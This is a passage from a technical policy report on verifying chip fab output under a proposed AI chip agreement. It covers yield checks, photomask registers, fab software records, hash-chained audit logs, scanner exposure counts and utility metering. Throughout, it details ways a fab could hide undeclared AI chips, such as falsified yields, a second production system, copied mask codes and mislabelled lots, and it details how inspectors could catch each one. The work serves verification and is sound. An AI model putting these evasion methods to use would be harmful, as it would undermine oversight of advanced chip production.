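candidate dies = dies sent for packaging + rejects destroyed + rejects kept for study

Inspectors would know the left-hand side from the number of finished wafers and the 64 dies on each. They could compare the right-hand side with the wafer test maps, the tester's record of whether each die passed or failed. At the model fab, the maps would contain 640,000 entries a month.

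The maps alone would not expose the false defect density. If the fab marked a random 15 percent of its good dies as failures, the pattern of passes and failures would match what the Poisson model predicts for a density of 0.12. Inspectors would learn more if the maps also recorded which test each die failed, because the fab would then have to report a believable fault for every hidden die, though it could copy those faults from real rejects.

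Inspectors could retest some of the rejects. If the 42,500 good dies were still among the 395,000 declared rejects, a random sample of 27 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Finding a single good die would not prove cheating, because poor contact with the probes can make a good die fail its first test, so inspectors would have to know how often this happens in honest testing. A competent cheat would remove the good dies before anyone could take a sample.

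If the fab removed the hidden chips, it would have to show inspectors 395,000 rejects but would have only 352,500. It could fill the gap with pieces of scrapped wafers or plain silicon, so inspectors would have to look at the dies as well as count them. Packagers commonly leave a sawn wafer on adhesive film and pick off the good dies, which leaves the rejects in their original positions. Inspectors who received the film could compare it with the map and ask about any empty space where the map showed a failure. They would also need to track the good dies, which is a separate custody problem.

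Inspectors could check for false results more directly by watching the tests, provided they could trust the test equipment. The fab could load software that failed good dies, so inspectors would need to approve the pass marks in advance and first test a wafer whose results they already knew. Suppose they watched 20 randomly chosen lots a month, the standard deviation between lots was 5 percentage points, and they raised an alarm when the declared yield of the other lots fell three standard errors below the yield they had seen. They would almost certainly notice a gap of 6.6 points, but they would miss a gap of about 3.3 points, equal to 21,000 dies a month, half the time.

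Inspectors could also compare the yields of other products. The model fab's phone chips come from the same machines, so if the defect density were really 0.12, a 100-square-millimetre phone die would have a yield of 88.7 percent instead of 90.5. The phone companies know how many good chips they received, and their figures could contradict the fab's. But the difference is less than two points, and the fab could account for the whole gap by claiming that the AI design was 20 percent more sensitive to defects. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, allows for such differences between designs of the same size by multiplying a die's area by its critical area ratio, the share of the area where a defect causes a fault.

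Inspectors could also compare one fab with another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC's largest sites use the same recipes, machine settings and yield management. If one site persistently had more defects than the others, the company would have to explain why. This would not help if the company falsified the figures for every site, and it would be less useful in China, where SMIC is the only foundry that mass-produces seven-nanometre-class processors.

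Supervised destruction would remove most of the benefit of reporting a false yield, since a good die recorded as a failure would be ground up. The model fab's real AI rejects weigh about half a tonne a month, so the work would be modest. But the fab would need to keep some of them, because engineers cut failed dies open to find out what went wrong and improve the process. An agreement could allow each fab to keep a fixed number for this purpose and require it to return the remains.

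## Could registers of photomasks and chip designs show what a fab prints?

Photomasks determine whether a wafer carries AI dies or phone dies. Inspectors could not learn this from wafer counts and yield checks, which measure only quantities. If inspectors had a complete register of a fab's designs and the masks that print them, the fab could make an unlisted chip only by using an unlisted mask or by hiding the chip on a listed one.

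### From layout file to mask store

The designer's layout file is a large database of polygons. *Fab Forensics*, a proposal by Bloom, Narahari and Simha for making fabs more trustworthy, explains that the foundry edits the file to suit its machines, for example by widening lines that are too thin to print.

Light blurs the finest features, so software next distorts the pattern on each mask until the blurred image is close to the intended shape. This step, called optical proximity correction, moves edges and adds tiny shapes that do not print but help their neighbours print sharply. The patterns on EUV masks no longer resemble those on the wafer, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC 2023 Keynote Product Announcements* (2023). Singh, in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*, says the work takes 30 million or more processor hours for a typical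 mask set, though he was writing for Nvidia, which sells software to speed it up.

A machine then writes each pattern onto a plate with electron beams. In an older industry survey reported by Semiconductor Digest, mask makers gave an average writing time of nearly 8.3 hours and up to 3.2 terabytes of data for one layer. After inspection, the plate goes to the fab's mask store, and the fab loads it into a scanner whenever a lot of wafers reaches that layer.

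TSMC has shown only relative mask counts. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars on TSMC's chart and found that the company uses 1.45 times as many masks at seven nanometres as at 16, and 1.35 times as many at five. AnandTech estimated 90 to 95 masks at seven nanometres and 75 to 80 at five. Other estimates for five nanometres range from about 70, which Cadence quoted from a cost analyst, to 81 in TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Shilov (2023), in *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*, reports that Nvidia's H100, made on a version of TSMC's five-nanometre process, uses 89.

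The mask count fell at five nanometres because one EUV mask replaces several of the older type. SMIC has no EUV scanners. Aki Fujimura, whose company D2S makes software for mask shops, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some sets needed more than 100 masks before EUV arrived. He added that companies without EUV would have to consider printing a layer in three or four passes.

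Mask prices are harder to find. Baas's lecture slides, *Photomasks*, quote AMD's technology chief, who in 2016 priced a mask set at $4 million for 14- and 16-nanometre chips and $8 million to $10 million for seven-nanometre ones, or roughly $100,000 a mask. A 2017 cost model on EUV Litho assumed $500,000 for each EUV mask. At those prices, a five-nanometre set with ten EUV masks and 65 others would cost about $11.5 million. This is a rough estimate from old prices, and SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that the cost of mask sets is rising much faster than wafer prices.

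The cost of a mask set would do little to deter a government that wanted a few hundred wafers of a hidden design. SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) spreads the price of a set over the wafers printed from it. At the model fab, $11.5 million spread over a year's 120,000 AI wafers adds about $96 to each. If a hidden design ran for only 300 wafers, the masks would cost about $38,000 a wafer, or $1,300 for each working die, while an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2025. For a single lot, the masks would cost about $16,000 a die, which makes a small run of a declared design much more attractive than a small run of a new one.

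Outside suppliers, such as the American firm Photronics, compete with chipmakers' own mask shops. Ten mask makers, including both kinds, answered the *2018 mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (2018). TSMC's *Mask Services* describes its own shop as the world's largest mask-making operation, while Taiwan Mask Group was still planning to launch masks for 22- and 28-nanometre chips. Because TSMC's mask shop and fab answer to the same management, a report from one is not independent evidence about the other.

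### What each company would file

A register could rest on cryptographic fingerprints, also known as hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. If anyone moves a single polygon in the file, the string changes completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the layout. A designer could therefore commit to a layout without showing it to anyone. The steps might run as follows:

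1. The designer files a hash of the finished layout, with a statement of what the chip does.
2. The mask shop files a hash of the corrected data for each plate and names the layout it came from.
3. The shop marks each plate with a permanent code, and reports every copy it makes and every plate it destroys.
4. The scanner records the code of the plate it uses for each lot, and the fab files those records.
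5. Inspectors arrive without notice, read the codes on plates in the store and the scanners, and examine some of the plates.

A register would require little paperwork. Chip History's *Rubylith mask-making economics* counted 271 designs below eight nanometres in 2018. At 85 masks each, that is about 23,000 plates, plus duplicates. Fabs need duplicates because EUV plates wear out sooner than older types. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron said the company keeps spares so that its scanners can run while other plates are cleaned or inspected. Each spare would need its own code, or a fab could pass off an extra plate as one already registered.

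Bloom and colleagues have worked out a scheme close to this, in which every computer that handles the design contains a security chip. The security chip signs a log of each edit, including the user, place and time. The mask printer adds a serial number for the production run, and the masks print the resulting hash onto every chip. A full record of three editing stages would take about 936 transistors per mask, which is trivial on a die with billions.

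Bloom and colleagues designed their scheme to protect an honest fab owner from a rogue employee, who they assume cannot open the computers. Under an AI agreement, the owner would be the suspect, and the designer, who checks the logs in the original scheme, might be an accomplice. The inspectorate would therefore have to supply the security chips, seal the computers and receive the logs itself. Bloom and colleagues concede that a resourceful attacker could find the hash on the mask and etch over it.

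### Linking a layout to its masks

Inspectors can't match a layout to its masks by comparing hashes, because correction alters every pattern. A layout can also have more than one valid set of mask data. Shilov quotes Nvidia as saying that a change in the fab's process often requires a new correction, so an honest foundry may file several sets for an unchanged design.

Inspectors could repeat the correction on a trusted computer and compare the results. They would need the foundry's software and its confidential models of how its machines print, and repeating the correction for a whole mask set would take those 30 million processor hours. They could instead check a sample if the designer and the mask shop divided their files into squares, each covering one square millimetre of the wafer, and filed a hash for every square. A scanner prints up to 858 square millimetres at a time, so with 89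 masks the average square would take about 400 processor hours. If a hidden die covered a quarter of a plate, a random sample of 11 squares from that plate would have about a 95 percent chance of including part of it. The foundry would reveal only the squares that inspectors chose.

Inspectors could also simulate what a mask would print and compare the result with the layout. Foundries already run such simulations to check their own corrections. The comparison could ignore small differences, so it would still work after the foundry revised its correction. A fairly crude model would probably be enough, since inspectors would only need to know whether the mask prints the declared circuit, not how well.

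Either check would establish only that two files agree, and the plate could still differ from its file. Mask shops already inspect plates for defects, but Bloom and colleagues point out that this does not catch changes made at the editing computers. Inspectors would have to use a machine they trusted to compare plates with the filed data. They could also compare images of the wafers with the layout. Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021) patented this approach in *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* as a way to detect swapped or added masks.

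### Which designs are AI chips?

Inspectors would still have to decide which of the listed designs count as AI chips. The notes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which the website If Anyone Builds It also carries, offer their two distinguishing marks, memory capacity and matrix circuits, only "as a snapshot", since designs will change, and they set no thresholds. Of the memory, a die's layout shows only the interface that connects to it. A rule based on layouts might use four features:

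| Feature of the layout | Other chips that share it | How a designer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Die close to the scanner's maximum size | Network switch chips, some server processors | Split the chip into several small dies |
| Large arrays of identical multiply units | Graphics chips for games; phone chips, on a smaller scale | Keep each die just below the limit |
| HBM interfaces along the edges | Some network and scientific processors | Use ordinary memory, or put the interface on a separate die |
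| Fast links to other chips | Network switch chips, server processors | Put the links on a separate die |

The multiply units would be hardest to leave out, because they do the work that makes the chip useful for AI. Designers create them by copying one block many times, so a reviewer with the layout file could count the copies.

American export controls show how hard it is to turn such a count into a limit. An October 2023 rule scored each chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and restricted sales to China of chips scoring 4,800 or more. The H100 scores about 15,800. The RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for video games, has no HBM but scored about 5,300, so the rule covered it too. Nvidia then sold a version in China that used the same die and scored about 4,700. The masks for a restricted chip and a permitted one can therefore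 be identical, so a rule for fabs would have to judge the die by its performance with every circuit switched on and running at full speed.

Small dies are a bigger gap. The export rule also covered chips that scored 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. An 80-square-millimetre die that matched the H100 on that measure would score about 1,550, just under the cutoff. Ten of them in one package would come close to an H100, though they would lose some speed exchanging data. Export officials can add up the score of a finished package, but an inspector at the fab would see only separate dies about the size of phone chips.

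The institute's claim holds up well for the AI chips that companies sell today, at least when compared with phone chips. It is weaker for gaming graphics chips, and it has not been tested against a designer who knows the rule and wants to avoid it. Negotiators could reverse the burden of proof, as the American foundry rule of January 2025 does, and treat every advanced die as an AI chip until a reviewer has seen the layout. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral bodies and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data that might suit this review. Designers would still be wary, because a leaked layout could cause widespread economic and security harm, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026).

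A reviewer would also need to see the layout to catch a customer like Sophgo, which allegedly passed Huawei's design to TSMC. Changing one polygon in Huawei's file would have given it a completely different hash. Inspectors would need a summary of the shapes that is similar for similar circuits, and Bloom and colleagues list how to design a good one among their open questions.

### Existing registers of layouts

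The United States and China already keep registers of chip layouts to protect designers against copying. Under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, an American designer who wants ten years' protection must register the layout with the Copyright Office within two years of first selling the chip, and deposit material that identifies the layout. Negotiators could use these registers as a legal model, but their contents would be of little use to inspectors, because registration is voluntary, the deposit can come long after production starts, and the deposited material does not identify the physical photomasks.

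### What a register would miss

One mask set can print any number of wafers, so even a perfect register would not limit how many declared chips a fab makes. Inspectors could count wafers from the scanners' exposure logs only if they could trust the fab's computers. Wear on the masks is a poor substitute for the logs. Russell said that a new type of pellicle, the thin film that keeps dust off a mask, lasts fewer than 10,000 wafer exposures, which is about a month of the model fab's AI production. Three hundred hidden wafers a month would wear it out only 3 percent faster, and the fab could attribute that to ordinary variation.

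A list of plates would also miss a hidden die on a shared plate. A scanner can block off part of a plate, so a fab could print the hidden die alone on some wafers. Several layers of a design can also share a plate to save money, as in the multi-layer mask service TSMC announced in 2007. The register would therefore have to record the position of every die on every plate. The random squares would catch a die missing from the filed layout, but not one the customer had filed under a false description.

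A fab with its own mask shop could also write a second set of plates and never report it. At 8.3 hours a plate, writing 89 plates would occupy one machine for about a month. In the *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95 percent of specialists agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers, an advanced type that few companies make. Inspectors could look for unreported EUV masks by watching these machines and accounting for every blank plate that the mask shop bought, as they would for wafers. In China, where SMIC prints without EUV, they would have to cover older writers and ordinary blanks, which are much more common.

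The extra plates would also have to be in the fab while the hidden lots moved through it. Inspectors who arrived unannounced and read every code could find them, unless the fab had copied codes from registered plates. In that case, the inspectors would need to find two plates with the same code or compare a suspect plate's pattern with the data on file.

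## Could a fab's own computer records serve as an audit trail?

Photomask codes are only one of the traces a lot leaves as it moves through a fab. Software runs most of an advanced fab, and several systems record where each lot goes and what each machine does to it. To keep a lot out of its records entirely, a fab would have to remove or falsify the lot's data in all of these systems.

### What each system records

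The fab's production software, the MES, stores the route for each product as an ordered list of steps and logs every lot into and out of every machine. The best public examples come from older fabs. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a thesis, uses data from a Bosch sensor plant in Germany. Each row of that data lists the machine, the times when the lot arrived, entered the machine and left it, and the number of wafers going in and coming out. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) reports that 22 lots at a fab owned by the disk-drive maker Seagate generated 10,865 such records, or about 490 per lot, each with 40 fields.

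The machines report to the fab's computers in a common language called SECS/GEM, a set of standards maintained by the trade association SEMI. One standard fixes the format of the messages, another defines what a machine must be able to report, and a third, HSMS, specifies how the messages are sent over the network. The messages include alarms, process readings and recipe settings. *SemiFA* (2026) names ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron among the equipment makers that use SECS/GEM. Fabs that handle 300-millimetre wafers add further standards, which, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30*, cover the arrival of each pod, the recipe and wafers for each job, the movement of each wafer inside the machine, and checks that a scanner has received the right photomask.

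*Transforming Siloed Manufacturing Data into Unified Insights* (Sampathkumaran and Schneider, 2025) describes the other systems at Intel's fabs. Fault-detection software collects sensor readings to spot machines about to fail. Process-control software detects measurements outside their normal range, dispatching software selects the next lot, and the transport system moves the pods. All of these systems send their data to a data warehouse at each site, and a central warehouse holds a second copy from every factory.

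Intel's MES handles about a million transactions a minute, and each factory generates about 6 billion sensor readings a day. At that rate, the model fab would generate about 150 million readings per lot. PDF Solutions' *The value of a semantic data model in semiconductor manufacturing* (2025) estimates that a very large fab produces 75,000 wafer movements, 360,000 recipe steps and 95 gigabytes of equipment data every minute, though the company sells software for managing such data. At 95 gigabytes a minute, a fab would produce the 800 terabytes that Intel stores per site in about six days. Fabs therefore probably discard most of their raw data, and inspectors who wanted it would have to ask early. Intel does archive seven years of selected data for audits.

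### The trail of one hidden lot

If the model fab ran one extra lot of its declared AI die through its normal systems, the lot would leave at least these records:

| Event | What the computers record | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Release into production | 25 blanks withdrawn, lot number, product, route | Warehouse stock system, MES |
| Each trip between machines | Pod number, pickup, delivery, time in storage | Transport system |
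| Each wait | Priority, choice of next machine | Dispatching software |
| Each process step | Pod arrival, recipe, path of each wafer, sensor readings | Machine's memory, MES, fault-detection database |
| Each exposure | Mask used, scanner settings | Scanner, MES, mask store |
| Each measurement | Film thickness, line width, alignment of layers, defects | Measuring tools, process-control database |
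| Each problem | Alarms, repeated steps, broken wafers | Machine's memory, MES |
| Wafer test | Result for every die, identity codes written into the chips | Testers, test database |
| Departure | Final wafer count, destination | MES, shipping system |
| Routine copying | Much of the above | Site and central data warehouses, archives |

If the model fab's lots left as many MES records as Seagate's, the fab would generate about 590,000 records a month, and 490 of them would come from the hidden lot. Nobody would find those 490 by reading, but software could look for disagreements between systems, such as a pod that the transport system delivered to an etching machine when the MES shows no lot there. Intel already labels its data with lot number, machine, time and process step so that engineers can combine records from different systems. Sampathkumaran and Schneider report that a query combining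 11 datasets now takes three seconds instead of 30 minutes.

An honest fab's records would disagree too. Time stamps, missing labels and differences in format make fab data hard to merge, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *High-Quality Data Needed To Better Utilize Fab Data Streams*. Intel's software reports conflicting chip identities and then uses approximate matching to reconcile them. Inspectors would need the records from before this clean-up, because it could remove the evidence they were looking for. They would also need several months of ordinary data to learn how many mismatches a fab normally has.

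### Keeping two sets of books

The fab's administrators could edit most of these records, because the company owns the MES, the transport and dispatching software, and the data warehouses that hold the copies. The logs inside the machines would be harder to edit, because a large fab has hundreds of machines from many makers, and each maker stores its logs differently.

A fab might find it easier to keep a hidden lot out of its official systems from the start. SEMI acknowledges in *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), a proposal for a more secure protocol, that a machine using HSMS cannot check which computer is giving it orders. When the usual computer disconnects, any software with the right network details can take over. A fab could therefore run its hidden lots from a second MES, which would automatically keep separate records of them. The official MES would show each machine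 as disconnected or idle while it worked on a hidden lot, and these gaps would appear across the machines in the order of the steps for making an AI chip.

The fab would also have to fill the gaps with something physically possible. A scanner exposes one wafer at a time, so the fab would have to log the lost minutes as a repair, a wait or a slower declared lot. If it claimed a slower lot, it would also have to change the pod's pickup time and its arrival at the next machine. An extra lot of a declared design would need the same masks as the declared lots, and a mask cannot be in two scanners at once. Some machines also change with use. Residue builds up in an etching chamber, for example, so its sensor readings drift with the number of wafers it has actually processed. If the log left out some of those wafers, engineers would seem to be cleaning the chamber too early.

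A careful programmer could automate all of this, but a cheat could much more easily record the lot as an engineering run, or as scrapped in its last week. Nearly every record would then be genuine, and the wafer balance would not reveal the lie. Computer records are therefore good for finding lots missing from the books, but they are unlikely to catch lots with a false explanation.

A fab could also keep accurate records but hide some of them from inspectors. Intel protects its foundry customers' data with a feature that rewrites each database query so that users get only the rows they have permission to see. A cheating fab could use a similar feature to leave undeclared lots out of inspectors' search results. To avoid this, inspectors would need to search a complete copy of the database on their own computers, and the fab would need a way to hide customers' secrets in that copy.

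Some records are outside the fab's control. Equipment makers maintain machines remotely, according to Golra, who develops products at the equipment-software company Agileo Automation. The maker would have its own records of many updates, remote sessions and service actions. If its engineer noted how many wafers a machine had processed, for instance, the fab could not later change that note. It is unclear how much production data makers keep, since fabs guard their recipes. A maker's records would also be weak evidence if it answered to the same government as the fab.

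### Factories caught with false records

Chinese steel mills are among the best-documented cases of factories falsifying production records to deceive inspectors. On 8 March 2021, the city of Tangshan issued a pollution alert that required heavy industry to cut production. Three days later, China's environment minister led a surprise inspection there and found four mills producing at high rates with falsified records (Reuters, 2021). SMM's *China's environmental body urges stricter enforcements of emergency emission reduction measures* reported that some of the companies had tipped each other off and deleted records. The city fined each mill 1 million yuan (about $154,000) and revoked its discharge permit, according to *China's steel city Tangshan vows to crack down on pollution*.

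Outside contractors did not always prevent falsification. In October 2021, a Tangshan court heard a case against employees of the steel company Songting, which may have been one of the same four, over records from the same month. Caixin Global's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021) reported that they were accused of fabricating production records by manipulating monitoring devices. An outside firm had maintained the devices since 2016, and the court heard that three of its former employees had helped for money. An inspectorate that relied on an equipment maker's records would face the same risk.

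These cases do not establish how long a scheme can last. The false records in Tangshan concerned an alert only three days old, but the practice was not new. In December 2016, the environment ministry had accused more than 20 companies of offences that included falsifying production data and evading inspections, according to DW's *Beijing names and shames polluters* (2016). South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection* describes similar findings in Henan province. Undiscovered schemes are missing from this history, so the average scheme could last much longer than these cases suggest. Inspectors in Tangshan could also easily tell a steel mill at high load from one that had cut back, whereas a fab making undeclared chips looks like any other busy fab.

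In the chip industry, the allegations concern staff who deceived their managers. SamMobile (2025), relaying an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reported claims that some Samsung engineers and managers had inflated yields and under-reported defects to meet targets. Samsung defended its practices as fair and transparent, according to GoodElectronics' *Workers pay the price for Samsung's race to the bottom*. In the earlier inquiry at Samsung's foundry, a physical shortfall in deliveries reportedly raised doubts about the data. If the claims are true, the figures were already false when they were entered, so protection against later editing would not have helped.

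### Making records hard to rewrite

An outside copy is the simplest protection. Intel already copies its fabs' data off-site to a central warehouse, but it controls both copies. Under an agreement, the fab would send selected records to a store that the inspectorate controlled. At a kilobyte each, the model fab's MES records would total only about 600 megabytes a month, but the sensor data would be far too large to send in full.

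A fab that refused to hand over its records could file a fingerprint of them instead, using the same kind of hash that could register chip layouts. Each day, it would compute a new hash from that day's records and the previous day's hash:

today's hash = H(today's records, yesterday's hash)

H is the hash function. Changing a record from March would change the hash for that day and every day after it, so the altered records would no longer match the hashes on file. The fab could arrange each day's records in a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Inspectors could then check one record without seeing the others. The model fab would log about 20,000 MES records a day, and proving that one of them was in the filed set would take about 15 other hashes.

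The blogger nacicankaya suggests in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC start doing something like this now. Chips commonly carry a permanent code identifying the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. TSMC would publish one hash for each batch of codes it added to its archive, without revealing the codes. The blogger assumes that TSMC has such an archive, which is likely but unconfirmed. The blogger also argues that insiders who stole process secrets might be able to alter production records, although photographing a screen requires much less access than editing a database.

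The proposal would be most useful for chips that already exist. A hash published today would make it hard to change the recorded number of dies TSMC made for Sophgo, for example. But a hash proves only that a record has not changed since the fab filed it, and the fab could have filed a false one. nacicankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to hide chips before governments cared about hidden chips. That is a fair answer for past production, but under an agreement a state would have a motive to falsify new records from the first day.

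Daily filing would still make cheating harder, much as the electronic mailbox does at enrichment plants. The fab would have to commit to a false history for a hidden lot every day for two or three months, without knowing when inspectors might arrive and count the pods. It could no longer wait until an inspection to delete records, as some of the Tangshan companies reportedly did. No fab is known to file such hashes with an outside body. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* proposes a related protection, using digital signatures or hashes to link design files, manufacturing data and finished chips. *Microelectronics that are continuously verifiable by their users* (Pattengale, 2023), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, points to databases that do not allow changes, but presents the wider goal as an "audacious vision".

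Signing data at the machine would address false entries more directly. Each machine would contain a secret key and use it to sign its messages, so the fab could not alter one without invalidating the signature. HSMS has no such protection. SEMI approved work on a secure version in October 2025, and Golra, writing before September 2026, described the effort as still in progress. The planned version would encrypt messages and prevent tampering on the network, but the fab's own computer could still change them after they arrived. The encryption scheme in *Secured SECS/GEM* has the same weakness, because the machine and the fab's computer share a key and either could forge a message from the other. That scheme added less than a millisecond to each message, which suggests that speed would not be a problem. Old machines would be an obstacle, because many run for decades on software that nobody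 can update, according to SEMI's *Breaking Point*. Inspectors might have to fit those with a separate, sealed signing device.

Inspectors could also arrive without notice, copy the logs in a machine's memory and compare them with the filed records. Suppose a fifth of the fab's machines had processed a hidden lot recently enough for their logs to cover it. If the fab had edited only its central records, inspectors who checked 14 machines at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one that had processed the lot. If the fab had also wiped nine tenths of the incriminating logs, they would have to check about 150 for the same chance. Such comparisons are only an idea, and inspectors would need each machine maker's help to read the logs and to tell an ordinary software reinstallation from a deliberate wipe.

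## Can output be estimated from machine use, electricity and water without trusting the fab?

Even if a fab falsifies its records, every hidden wafer has to go through machines that use electricity, water and gas. Inspectors could measure machine use and the consumption of all three themselves. Lithography scanners are the obvious place to start, because they print every layer of every wafer and a fab has only a limited number of them.

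### The most a scanner could print

An exposure is one pass of a wafer through a scanner with one photomask. The number of exposures a fab can make in a month is:

exposures = scanners × hours × availability × wafers per hour

Inspectors can estimate the most exposures a scanner could make in a month by multiplying the hours in the month by the scanner's availability, which is the share of time it is in working order, and by the number of wafers it handles an hour. Dividing that total by the number of exposures each wafer needs gives an upper limit on wafers. For example, an EUV scanner that is available for 75 percent of a 720-hour month and handles 160 wafers an hour can make 86,400 exposures, enough for 4,320 wafers with 20 EUV layers each.

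The rate of 160 wafers an hour is for ASML's NXE:3600D. Van Gerven, a journalist at the trade magazine Bits&Chips, reports that its successor, the NXE:3800E, exceeds 220 at the same light dose. ASML (2023) also showed the older model reaching 185. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a version rated at 260 or more for 2027 or 2028.

An availability of 75 percent also looks low. ASML's newest type of EUV scanner, high-NA, had reached 84 percent availability by July 2026, when it was still short of what customers need for mass production (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Published figures for the established type exceed 90 percent.

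Twenty EUV layers is about right for a three-nanometre process. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives up to 14 for TSMC's five-nanometre process and more than 20 at three nanometres. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts Samsung's reported count at two nanometres in the high twenties.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Availability | Exposures per wafer | Most wafers per month |
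|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D, starting figures | 160 | 75% | 20 | 4,300 |
| NXE:3600D, best published speed | 185 | 90% | 20 | 6,000 |
| NXE:3800E, three-nanometre process | 220 | 90% | 20 | 7,100 |
| NXE:3800E, five-nanometre process | 220 | 90% | 14 | 10,200 |
| Older scanner, three exposures per layer | 275 | 75% | 60 | 2,500 |
| Older scanner, four exposures per layer | 275 | 75% | 80 | 1,900 |

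The last two rows apply to a fab without EUV. According to AnandTech, the latest non-EUV scanners handle 275 wafers an hour, but they would need three or four passes to replace each EUV layer, so 20 layers would take 60 to 80 exposures. The rows leave out the wafer's coarser layers, which the same scanners may also have to print.

The number of exposures per layer also depends on the recipe. Some fabs print a pattern once and multiply its lines by depositing and etching films, which takes fewer exposures but more work on other machines. An outsider who does not know the recipe could misjudge output by a wide margin, which is one difficulty in estimating SMIC's capacity.

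### Why scanners print far less than they could

In practice, scanners fall well short of these limits. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses ASML's figures for the total number of wafers its EUV scanners had exposed worldwide, with a fitted curve to fill in the quarters for which ASML gave no total. It estimates that by the end of 2022 the average scanner was making about 904 exposures a day, or fewer than 40 an hour. At that rate and with 20 layers per wafer, a scanner would print about 1,400 wafers a month, less than a third of the starting figure.

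Chen could not tell why the number was so low. The scanners may have been idle more than 60 percent of the time, or they may have run slowly because engineers used a high light dose to reduce random printing errors. Research wafers and repeated exposures of the same layer would also take up time. The average covers scanners at every stage of use, so a busy production fab would probably do better. Even so, a fab could give any of these explanations for missing machine time.

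Suppose every product at the model fab has 20 EUV layers. On the starting figures, seven scanners could print 30,240 wafers a month, almost exactly the 30,000 the fab declares. But if the scanners ran at 185 wafers an hour with 90 percent availability, they could print about 42,000. The difference of 12,000 wafers is 40 times the 300 hidden wafers a month that inspectors might aim to detect. Those 300 would need 6,000 exposures, or less than 38 hours of scanner time in total across the seven machines.

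A fab could also mislead inspectors about how many exposures it needs. It could overstate how often engineers find a misaligned pattern, strip off the resist and expose the wafer again, because outsiders would not know the true rate. It could also overstate the number of layers in a chip. If it declared 20 EUV layers for an AI die that needed only 14, its 10,000 AI wafers would appear to use 60,000 more exposures than they did. It could use those exposures to print about 4,300 more wafers of the same die. A register of photomasks would reveal the false layer count.

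### A sealed counter on each scanner

A counter would show inspectors how many exposures the scanners had made, not just how many they could have made. It might consist of a sensor that counted wafers entering the scanner and a reader for the code on each photomask, in a sealed case that sent the data directly to the inspectorate. The fab controls the scanner's own logs but would not control this counter. Nobody appears to have built one for this purpose.

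The total number of EUV exposures would help inspectors only a little. The model fab makes about 600,000 exposures a month, and 300 hidden wafers would add 1 percent. If the fab normally repeated 2 percent of its exposures, it could hide the extra wafers by claiming to repeat 3 percent.

Inspectors would learn much more by counting the exposures made with each mask. Every wafer of the AI die is exposed once with each of its 20 EUV masks, so each mask's count should equal the number of wafers plus any repeat exposures. Repeats should be common on difficult layers and rare on easy ones, whereas hidden wafers would raise every mask's count by the same amount. Suppose the fab declared 10,000 AI wafers a month, but even the least-used mask averaged 10,300 exposures a month over several months. Repeats probably wouldn't explain the extra 300. The fab could still claim that they were engineering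 wafers, but it would then have to show them to inspectors or prove that it had destroyed them.

The counters would also record any mask whose code was missing from the register. They would need to cover every scanner in the building. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared machines, which Baker lists as a separate route to making secret chips at declared fabs. The maker's engineers open scanners for repairs and upgrades, so inspectors would have to check the seals and recalibrate the counter after each visit.

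### Electricity, water and gas per wafer

Baker also suggests monitoring what fabs buy, to catch one that reports its machines honestly but understates its production. Electricity and water are useful to monitor because a fab could hardly bring in enough of either without a cable or a pipe. Inspectors would need their own meters, since the bills could be false.

The best public figures come from TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. In 2025, the company used 34.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 153 litres of tap water for each mask layer on a 300-millimetre wafer. If the model fab matched these averages and all its products had 85 mask layers, each wafer would take about 2,950 kilowatt-hours and 13 cubic metres of water. The fab would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a month, a steady draw of about 120 megawatts.

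TSMC's average electricity use per wafer covers processes that differ widely. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) put the company's 2024 capacity above 16 million wafers, which works out at no more than about 1,600 kilowatt-hours for each wafer it could have made. Older products use less electricity and water because they need fewer layers and simpler machines. In 2020, imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, calculated that a two-nanometre wafer takes about 3.5 times as much electricity as a 28-nanometre one and 2.3 times as much ultrapure water, which fabs use to rinse wafers.

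Electricity use does not follow production closely over time either. From 2022 to 2023, TSMC's electricity use per layer rose from 27.7 to 40.5 kilowatt-hours. Its total electricity use rose by only about 10 percent, so, by calculation, the number of layers it made fell by about a quarter. An inspector who knew only the total electricity use would have concluded that output had risen.

New fabs make it harder to estimate output from power and water, because they use both for months before they make anything to sell. In 2025, TSMC's new fabs used about 20 percent of its tap water while still qualifying their processes. Without them, its water use per layer would have been 122 litres instead of 153.

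### How much of the load depends on output?

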